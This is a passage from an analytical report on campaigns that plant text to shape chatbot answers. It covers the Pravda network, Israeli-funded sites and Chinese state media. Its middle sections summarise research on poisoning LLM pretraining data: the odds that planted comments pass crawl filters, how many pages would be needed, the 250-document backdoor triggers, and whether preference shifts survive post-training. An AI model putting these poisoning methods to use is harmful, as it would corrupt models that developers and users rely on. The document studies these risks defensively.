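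DFRLab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst searched for links to Pravda domains on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that such links had multiplied since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The links alone don't show why people added them. Some of those people may have been working for the network, while others may have found a Pravda page when looking for a source, as happens in a data void.

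Operators used Wikipedia this way long before ChatGPT, because its human readers alone made it a worthwhile target. The United States sanctioned the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Moscow think tank, in 2021 for working with Russian intelligence. Reports in 2022 showed that Wikipedia pages in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese referred to the foundation.

Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reuse its text, so copying the whole encyclopedia is legal. Russia already has one large copy, Ruwiki, which launched in 2023 and changed the entries that matter to the Kremlin. Its article on the 2022 killings in Bucha calls them a "provocation". Ruwiki is openly Russian, whereas the SDA's clones appear designed to hide their origin.

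Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubts that the clones can last. Rogers, who had not heard of the SDA's plans before, told Bloomberg that a copy, known as a fork, rarely succeeds for long without a large body of editors to keep it up to date. That is surely true for human readers, who have no reason to prefer a stale encyclopedia to a fresh one. It matters less if the clones are meant for crawlers, since a page needs to be online only when the crawler visits. But nearly all of a clone's text duplicates Wikipedia's, so a developer who removes duplicates before training may discard much of it, though perhaps not the few pages that the agency rewrote.

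### Imitation research and forged news

The operators of the International Burke Institute used a simpler method than the World Center's rewriting to make their material look respectable. The institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. It published stolen scientific studies under the names of invented authors, according to an OpenAI investigation described in *Russische Propaganda und das Wort, das sie entlarvte* (Januschewsky, 2026). One German text called Germany's former "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor-Koalition", leaving the Russian word for a traffic light untranslated.

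In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote the institute. *Russia's AI disinformation campaign linked to Israel-based think tank* (Şimşek, 2026) reports that the same accounts wrote posts for several Telegram channels. One of these channels, Lahme Ente (German for "lame duck"), had about 20,000 subscribers. NDR found a channel of that name among the sources of the German Pravda site. If it is the same channel, ChatGPT wrote propaganda that the Pravda network copied onto the open web, where other chatbots could find it.

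Forgers also use the names of real news outlets. According to Wannenmacher (2026), in *Russische Medienfälschungen*, NewsGuard has counted 906 fake reports in Russian campaigns that carried the branding of real media such as Der Spiegel. One was an article falsely attributed to the French magazine Le Point. Three days later, Google's AI overview presented its contents as true. This is weak evidence that the forger was targeting AI systems, because a fake magazine page deceives people just as well.

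### Israel's contracts

The plainest statement of intent comes from a contract to work for a democracy, Israel. Clock Tower X, a company run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for part of its course, signed the contract on 27 August 2025 to work for Israel through the advertising firm Havas Media. It was worth $6 million over four months, according to the public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's (2025), and it is public because Parscale had to register as a foreign agent. Under the contract, the company would create websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025).

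The phrase is clumsy, but Parscale has made its meaning clear. In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, he confirmed that he was using websites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The newspaper identified at least 11 of them, including a supposed fact-checking site called Fact Signal and one called Truth About Iran. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) found that sites in the network were publishing articles saying Iranians had "celebrated" the American and Israeli strikes on Iran within days of the attack in late February 2026. Parscale denies that his work is a foreign influence campaign. He says he is correcting false Iranian claims and making sure that AI systems have accurate information.

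It is harder to say how much Israel spends on chatbots. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which carries an investigation by Drop Site News, puts the contract at 46.5 million dollars. That appears to be the total since 2025: the first 6 million, 9 million from a revised agreement in December, and 31.5 million in a filing that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) received in June. But the June filing describes a national campaign against antisemitism and doesn't mention GPT. Its payment schedule is seven monthly instalments of 4.5 million dollars for "Digital Advertising". The original contract also required at least 80% of the content to suit young audiences on TikTok, Instagram and similar platforms. Most of the money may therefore have gone on reaching people directly.

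Most of Clock Tower X's sites draw a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site. Low readership alone, as with the Pravda network, is weak evidence that sites are written for AI systems, but here a contract and the contractor's own account also support that conclusion.

Piro, a second American firm working for Israel, has designed its site more visibly for chatbots. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the site, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published over 100 unsigned articles in less than a month. Each headline is a question that a user might type, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The site also has an llms.txt, a file that is meant to make a website easier for language models to read and has little use for ordinary search engines. 404 Media tested three of the articles with detection software,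 which classed them all as AI-written, although such software makes mistakes. Piro's filings include invoices for a million dollars and describe the purpose as educating the American public, while Piro sells a service on its own website for shaping what AI systems say about a brand.

Unlike anything the SDA planned, all these sites state somewhere that a contractor runs them for Israel. This disclosure matters legally and to anyone who opens the page, but it matters less to someone who reads only a chatbot's summary, which may leave it out.

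### China, Iran and the gaps in the record

For other states, the evidence of intent is thin. China has a large apparatus for foreign propaganda. Hanhijärvi names party departments, ministries and the army among the bodies involved, but notes that their exact roles are hard to establish. The apparatus also includes Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish state media under other names. DFRLab found that these sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such code, so it saved only empty pages. It can read the paid press releases on the same sites because they are plain text, including one from the state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. This suggests that the operators did not build the sites with crawlers in mind.

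The Iranian campaign with the seven invented journalists is no clearer evidence of an interest in chatbots. Detector Media's *LLM grooming*, a survey of how states influence chatbots, lists China, Iran and Venezuela as countries that experiment with using AI to manipulate opinion, but its only examples of text planted for models to read are Russian and Israeli.

Other governments may also be trying. Israel's contracts are public because its contractors work in the United States, and the SDA's plans because somebody leaked them. If a government hired a firm in a country without a disclosure law and prevented leaks, outsiders would have only odd-looking websites to interpret.

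### What contractors tell their clients

Contracts and plans are better evidence of intent than web design, but the people who write them are selling something. In a leaked video, the SDA offered prospective partners "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks", according to Ukrinform's *Putin's troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU*. An agency that advertises this way may add AI to a proposal because the client is interested in AI. The line about "training" six platforms shows what someone at the agency thought the Kremlin would pay for, but the Kremlin may not have asked for it.

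Reports of success need the same caution. The SDA credited a false story about President Volodymyr Zelensky buying his mother two apartments in Dubai with 86 million views, 10 million of which came from its own paid "project contractors". It claimed 10.6 million views for a story about Pashinyan and a French villa, and listed fact-checks and denials as signs of impact, but Pashinyan still won. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" in getting AI systems to use its material but declined to provide data. The Washington Examiner tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites. The systems might still have absorbed some of the text without citing it, so neither the team's claim nor the Examiner's test settles whether the effort worked.

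Contractors can exaggerate their results more easily with chatbots than with social media. A client can look up how many people watched a video, even if some of the viewers are fake, but can't inspect a model to check whether an article changed anything. A contractor who reports 500 "trainings" a month is counting his own work, and the client has no simple way to find out what it achieved.

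## How planted text gets into training data

Extraction software or a filter may discard a contractor's text before training. Even if a model trains on the text, the effect may be slight, and post-training may remove it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds at most of these steps. They used the published tools behind Dolma 3, an open training collection, and studied the comments that readers leave under articles and blog posts. Someone can post comments on thousands of websites without owning any of them. The chance that a planted comment reaches the final collection is a product of three probabilities:

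P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to attempts that passed the previous step. The estimates are 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, which multiply to about 0.0013, so roughly one attempt in 750 succeeds.

### Publication and crawling

Common Crawl is the public archive that supplies nearly all the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from one of its 2025 archives and found comments on 3.4% of them.

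That figure probably overstates an attacker's chances. A page can display comments without accepting new ones from strangers, and in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If a campaign could use only those pages, the overall chance would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. To avoid harming real websites and their users, Graf and colleagues worked on saved pages, replacing existing comments with their own text. Those comments had already got past any spam filter or moderator, but an automated campaign's comments would still have to. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler never visits a page, or visits before the comment appears, because every page in the sample was already in the archive.

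Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers who want its text for training data download snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces on a published schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot is taken before they undo a bad edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) used 18 months of edit records to estimate that well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for the other language editions it examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and most were higher than the English figure.

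Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they think such high rates are unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive IP addresses. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. For propaganda, the more important finding is that an edit can enter training data even if almost no one sees it, so a failed attempt to launder a claim through Wikipedia may still have influenced a model.

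How much this matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the training text. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data in an earlier version of the Dolma collection, but only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3. The two figures use different units, so they exaggerate the decline, but the rest of the web clearly makes up a larger share than before. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, which partly offsets its small share.

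### Extraction, deduplication and filters

A saved web page contains menus, scripts and layout code as well as its main text. Extraction software is designed to keep only the main text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments, which were short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words.

Advertisements did much worse at getting text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on saved pages and found no text advertisements. As with the Glassbridge sites, the JavaScript that loads the advertisements doesn't run during the crawl, so the archive holds mostly empty placeholders. Even when a browser ran the code, most advertisements appeared in sealed frames whose text the extraction software can't read.

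Next come deduplication, which removes repeated documents, and a series of filters. Deduplication made no difference to the comments, because each sat on a page that was otherwise unique. The filters were much stricter:

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
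| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The rule-based filters reject pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short or too long, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. The language filters keep a page only if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two common English words. The quality filter is another classifier, which scores how closely a page resembles text the developers consider good.

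None of these filters checks whether a page's claims are true. In one test, Graf and colleagues planted a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and the page passed the quality filter with a score about 300 times the threshold for its topic. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to improve their chances, but the survival rate barely changed. This makes sense if passing the filters depends mostly on the host page. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones.

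These numbers come from one developer's filters. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs, and stricter or looser filters could change the result severalfold. The estimate also doesn't apply to other languages, because a developer building a German collection, for example, would replace the English filters.

### How many attempts 250 documents would take

To get n documents into the collection, an attacker has to try about n / p pages, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 documents, which at a 0.13% success rate takes 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. They give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for a lower success rate, and consider this within reach of automated commenting. Their introduction puts the rate at 0.15%, which would reduce the number to about 167,000, but their figures for the separate steps support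 0.13%.

The 190,000 pages are picked at random from the crawl, and almost none of them have comments. Only about 6,300 would carry a planted comment. But if we count only pages that accept comments without an account, the attacker would have to try around 820,000 pages.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than the whole Wikipedia share of Dolma 3. To reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments. Each affected document would also contain only one planted comment, whereas a Wikipedia article consists entirely of Wikipedia text.

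Some developers now use a language model to rephrase each web page, usually in the style of an encyclopedia, and train the new model on the result. Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text survives when a small OpenAI model rewrites it. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Backdoors depend on text such as strings of random characters, which survived in 1.2%, and hidden trigger phrases, which survived in 6.7%. Rewriting may even improve the style of the claims it keeps. A slanted account of a war is also made of ordinary sentences, but nobody has tested whether its slant survives.

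### What the 250-document experiment showed

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The experiment tested something much narrower than whether 250 propaganda articles could change what a chatbot says about a war, although commentators often repeat the result as if it showed that.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. An example on Anthropic's website opens with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate and becomes nonsense after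 the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were too few to create this backdoor. Surprisingly, larger models needed no more poisoned documents than small ones. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them. Earlier researchers had measured the poison needed as a percentage of the training text, which made larger models seem harder to attack.

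A backdoor probably needs few planted passages because its trigger appears in no ordinary text. Suppose a model learned how to continue a phrase only from how often each continuation followed it in training. If N ordinary passages and k planted passages contain the phrase, the planted continuation gets a probability of k / (N + k). For a backdoor trigger, N is zero, so the probability is 1 however large the rest of the training data is. But if 100,000 ordinary passages discuss who governs Crimea, 250 planted ones give the planted answer a probability of only about 0.25%.

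Real models don't work exactly like this. They need some repetition to learn anything, as the failure with 100 documents shows, and they also generalise from related text. But the count suggests that planted text would have the most influence on subjects that few other people have written about. One such subject is the invented Danish pilot Jepp Hansen, at least until fact-checkers write about him.

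Souly and colleagues tested a trigger that made the model produce gibberish and, in a second set of experiments, one that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also suggest that more complex behaviour might require more data.

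Even for a backdoor, 250 comments aren't equivalent to the 250 poisoned documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50, so the documents contained more than 30 times as much planted text as 250 surviving comments would. Most of that text was gibberish, which a quality filter might well reject, but the estimate of 190,000 pages assumes the documents would survive at the same rate as readable comments.

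### Can planted text change a preference?

Graf and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to propaganda. They tried to make models favour the first company in each of three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers praising the favoured company. They mixed 40 of these into the training text and kept 20 for testing.

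The test compares two probabilities. The researchers ask whether the model assigns a higher probability to an answer that praises Citroën over Renault, or to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would choose Citroën about half the time. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained each model on clean example conversations. This table shows how many percentage points the preference for the favoured companies rose, compared with a clean model of the same size:

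| Parameters | Before post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

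Before post-training, the biggest model chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time at the highest rate of planted text, up from 52.5%. The effect needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about these companies could be affected.

The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data, as it did for backdoors. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the same percentage meant more planted tokens. The smallest model at 0.01% was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and moved by 9.5 points. The largest at 0.001% was trained on about 520,000 and moved by 11.2. This is a rough comparison between models that differ in other ways, but if it held for commercial models, an attacker wouldn't have to plant more text as training collections grew.

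Still, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments of the length tested for the inclusion estimate. At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many comments into the training data, about 40 times as many as for 250 documents. The result would be a mild preference for Citroën in a model that previously showed no real preference.

### What post-training removes

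Post-training reduced the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate of planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Each of the three pairs had 20 test questions, so a difference of 2.6 points is one or two answers out of 60. All six results for the two largest models are positive, which is weak evidence of a small real effect, but none is convincing on its own.

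The format of the planted text also mattered. The table's figures come from text formatted as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, which is easy to filter out. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels and left plain questions and answers, models of every size still shifted strongly in pretraining. After post-training, though, the largest model showed no effect (−0.3 points). Propaganda on the web looks much more like this plain text than like a labelled conversation.

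Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported more persistent effects from an earlier experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Some planted conversations favoured one product over another, and others asserted falsehoods. After post-training on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers, the models still tended to favour the promoted products and repeat the falsehoods. The 7-billion-parameter model output the false claim that Texas is smaller than California, with a false area for each state. This is a stronger result than a preference between car makers, because the planted text had to outweigh correct information.

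The amounts of planted text don't explain the disagreement very well. At 0.1%, the largest model in the later study was trained on about 52 million planted tokens, compared with 100 million in the earlier one. The post-training data also differed, which may matter more, but neither group tested this. Commercial developers use far more post-training than either group did, on much larger models. If the weakening continues as models get larger, little of a planted preference would remain in those models, but the 7-billion-parameter result is a reason to doubt a simple trend.

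Zhang and colleagues also reported that a backdoor making a model output gibberish persisted when planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens. It was the only attack they tried at rates below 0.1%. A trigger meant to disable a model's safety training didn't measurably survive post-training even at 0.1%.

### Medical misinformation

The best-known evidence on false claims that make up 0.001% of training data comes from medicine. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added invented medical articles to the Pile, an older open training collection. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

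An older OpenAI model had written 50,000 of the articles for less than 100 dollars. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, including medical exam questions, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning. The supplement by Alber and colleagues lists ordinary prompts that drew out the harmful text, such as the words "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, although a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describes the prompts as adversarial.

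The models in this experiment completed sentences and weren't chatbots. The supplement describes no post-training, the step that removed most of the effect in the comment experiment. The researchers also inserted the articles directly into the training text, so the articles didn't have to get past a crawler or a filter. They did consider which parts of the Pile an outsider could have reached, and classed Common Crawl as vulnerable and PubMed, the collection of medical research, as stable. Most medical terms in the Pile come from PubMed, but Common Crawl contributes enough to matter.

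*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek et al., 2026) extends the medical result to politics and suggests that a sustained campaign could leave lasting biases in later models. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper doesn't test it. Experiments so far have planted single claims, which a researcher can mark as present or absent in an answer, and none has tried to plant a narrative.

### What doesn't transfer to state networks

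The Pravda network publishes on its own sites instead of relying on other sites' comment sections, so the first probability in the formula, the chance that a page can carry the text, is effectively 1. Its operators also control the whole page, including the layout and the files that guide crawlers. Extraction software is designed to keep articles, whereas it may discard comments as clutter.

Planted material is also much easier to remove when the people planting it own the sites. The rule-based filters include lists of blocked addresses, and one entry can remove everything on a domain. If a developer blocked thousands of unrelated blogs to remove planted comments, the blogs' own posts would be lost too. Even so, researchers have found state media in real training collections.

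Deduplication did not remove the comments, but it may discard many of the network's copied articles. It would usually miss translations, since most deduplication compares wording. It would also usually miss copies on sites that surround the article with enough other text, depending on how the developer compares pages. A quality filter may remove poorly translated articles, which, unlike the comments, do not appear on respectable pages.

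These networks do publish a large volume of text. If 3.7 million Pravda articles average 500 tokens each, which is a guess, they total about 1.9 billion tokens. That is 0.012% of a collection the size of FineWeb, which is within the range of rates that Graf and colleagues tested, and in absolute terms it is far more planted text than any of their models was trained on. But the articles cover many thousands of stories in dozens of languages, whereas each experimental model was trained repeatedly on 40 short texts about one pair of companies. The estimate also assumes that every article is crawled and survives deduplication and filtering. The share supporting any one claim would be a small fraction of 0.012%, except for the few stories that the network repeats most.

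The same volume of planted text makes up a much larger share of the training data in a language with little text. If a developer has only 10 billion tokens in a language, 20,000 articles of 500 tokens each would make up 0.1% of the data, the highest rate in these experiments. The German Pravda site alone has published more than 800,000 articles.

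## How state-controlled media shifts what models say

A government that controls its country's press already publishes fluent articles in bulk on sites that look respectable, so it faces few of the obstacles that stop a planted comment. It can also prevent others from publishing a different account. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tests whether this affects what chatbots say about governments. It combines six studies, most of them about China. Only one is a causal experiment, and it used a small open model. The other five look for traces of state media in training data and in commercial models' answers. They can show a pattern that state media influence would produce, but they can't establish that it was the cause.

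### State text in the training data

CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls, contains 189.5 million documents in Chinese. Waight and colleagues compared these documents with news that China's Publicity Department scripts for the press and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app.

The researchers' web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* describes software that splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and scores the similarity of two documents from 0 (no shared runs) to 1 (identical runs). A score of 0.2 counts as a match, which means that two documents of equal length with no repeated runs share a fifth of their runs. Such an overlap nearly always comes from copying or quotation, so a critic's article that quotes an official speech at length would also match.

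About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention the party's plenums, the share reached 24%. The overall share is 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison favours state media because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages hosted at Wikipedia's own address. However, Chinese government and court websites alone supply 1.65% of the collection, so official text also exceeds Wikipedia when both are counted by web address.

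Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The rest had spread to other sites.

Li and colleagues counted by address instead. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, which they extracted from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. By their count, state media supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages. The two results fit together surprisingly well, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The collections and definitions differ, so this is partly luck, but a count by address clearly misses most official text that other sites have copied. The shares for other languages are probably too low for the same reason:

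| Language | Share of pages from state media | Of these, from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share can be harmless, as in Nynorsk and Māori, where it comes from independent public broadcasters. The table also doesn't show which government is behind the text. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, has published in Uyghur for decades, so part of the Uyghur share may come from US-funded media rather than Chinese state media.

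FineWeb-2 contains only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so 17.8% of them is roughly 30,000 articles. The Pravda network reportedly publishes 10,000 articles a day, so it produces that many in three days.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%. Their output more than doubled in 2016, but Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in the share since late 2024 to publishers who opted out of crawling. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. When a public broadcaster blocks crawlers, it protects its work from AI companies but leaves more of the remaining news to governments that want their work copied.

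### What extra state text does to a model

Commercial developers might have filtered out official text before training, and outsiders can't inspect their data. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for signs that commercial models had memorised such text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 1,000 phrases distinctive of Chinese state media and 1,000 distinctive of general Chinese web text. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones.

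A completion passed the test if changing fewer than 40% of its characters would have produced the expected ending, which is a fairly generous threshold. Official Chinese rhetoric is also formulaic, so a model could sometimes guess an ending from similar speeches. The result makes it likely that the models had trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

To test whether state-controlled media changes a model's answers, the researchers had to train a model themselves. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that they used Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, because it had seen little or no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining with scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese text from CulturaX. They then asked each version, and a baseline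 model given no extra documents, questions about Chinese politics. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. If the extra text had no effect, each version would win about half the comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model won nearly 80%.

Retraining the model on 64,000 scripted articles made an obvious difference in the text of its answers. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy.

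The researchers chose which text each version received, so this is good causal evidence. But the 80% figure overstates the effect specific to propaganda, because some of the rise above 50% comes from training on Chinese web text of any kind. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the project's website, shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general Chinese text. The general text also contains copied official material, and censors have already removed much of the criticism from it.

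The experiments with planted comments used one-sentence claims about companies. Waight and colleagues came much closer to testing a narrative, because they used real state news and asked about subjects that the news covers only indirectly.

The size of the effect in a current commercial model is harder to estimate. Llama 2 was small and nearly three years old when the paper appeared. It had also seen almost no official Chinese text, so its output could shift a lot. And the new documents came at the end of its pretraining, when they have the most influence. The researchers raise this last problem themselves in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. In a commercial model's training data, state media is scattered among trillions of words, and the model then goes through much more post-training, so each article probably matters less. But the model may have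 seen millions of these articles instead of 6,400.

Training on Chinese state media also made the model's answers in other languages more favourable. The effect was strongest in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, because the model breaks their text into some of the same pieces. The effect was weaker in English than in Chinese.

### The same question in two languages

That difference suggested a test for commercial models. If they had learned from Chinese state media as Llama did, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Comparing the same model's answers in both languages also removes any difference between companies.

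Nine human raters compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance. The second result counts against the simpler explanation that the model's answers are generally more positive in Chinese, or that translation makes them seem so.

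The researchers then used language models as judges to compare many more answers. The Chinese answer won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with real users' questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

In the main tests, GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so a judge could have shared the slant it was meant to detect. This doesn't weaken the results much, because the human raters' figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the model judge's, and a later replication used a panel of six models from five companies. The researchers also randomised the order of the answers and translated each pair so the judge could read both in one language.

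A bigger limitation is that the judges recorded only which answer was more favourable, so an answer that calls China a democracy counts the same as one that merely mentions an extra economic success. The test also doesn't show which answer is more accurate. The Chinese answers are more favourable only relative to the English ones, and English-language coverage of China has slants of its own.

The language of a question may also signal the user's culture. Someone who asks in Chinese is more likely to be Chinese, and a model may have learned to give such users the answer they expect. The people who rated its Chinese answers in post-training may also have had different preferences from those who rated its English ones. These explanations are hard to separate from press control, since a government that controls the news also influences what people expect to read and dare to write. The Llama experiment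 shows that state media can produce a language gap, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's gap comes from state media.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond China by asking four commercial models 6,051 questions about leaders and institutions in 37 countries. Each country is home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. This restriction excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, whose text no single government controls. Each model answered in English and in the national language.

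The less free a country's press, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language. For countries with a free press, there was little difference between languages, and in some the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

The researchers stress that this result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from freer ones in many other ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen, have little text online, and developers probably spend less effort on post-training in them. A model with little training data in a language might repeat official descriptions even without censorship.

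The models tested in the paper were obsolete by the time it came out, so the researchers repeated the studies on 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 countries (the original 37 and China), they report a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. A linear fit would therefore account for about four-fifths of the variation between countries. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

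The replication also handled refusals better. In the original studies, the judges compared refusals with real answers, and the refusals usually lost. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the page for this part of the replication, the researchers now exclude any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

The newer models also completed memorised phrases far more often, and still completed state phrases at least as often as general ones. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test, which *Memorization Evidence* lists, though larger models are also known to memorise more. The older models could write up to 64 tokens and the newer ones up to 256, and the scoring software now accepts the expected ending anywhere in the output, so longer outputs have more chances to match. The newer models were also told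 to continue the text without comment. These changes don't affect the comparison between state and general phrases within each model.

### Influence without a plan

State control of the media can change what models say even if no propaganda official has thought about chatbots. The simple formula used earlier, k / (N + k), gives the planted answer about a 0.25% chance when there are 250 planted passages (k) among 100,000 ordinary ones (N). A government that controls its press can reduce N as well as increase k, whereas a propagandist abroad can only increase k. If censorship and fear leave only 1,000 of the ordinary passages, 250 official passages give the official answer a 20% chance.

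Waight and colleagues call this "institutional influence". Co-author Margaret Roberts told UC San Diego that the findings aren't evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies want to please those governments. This isn't LLM grooming in the narrow sense, because nobody published the material to change a model. A reader of a chatbot's answer may not notice the difference. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart says that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

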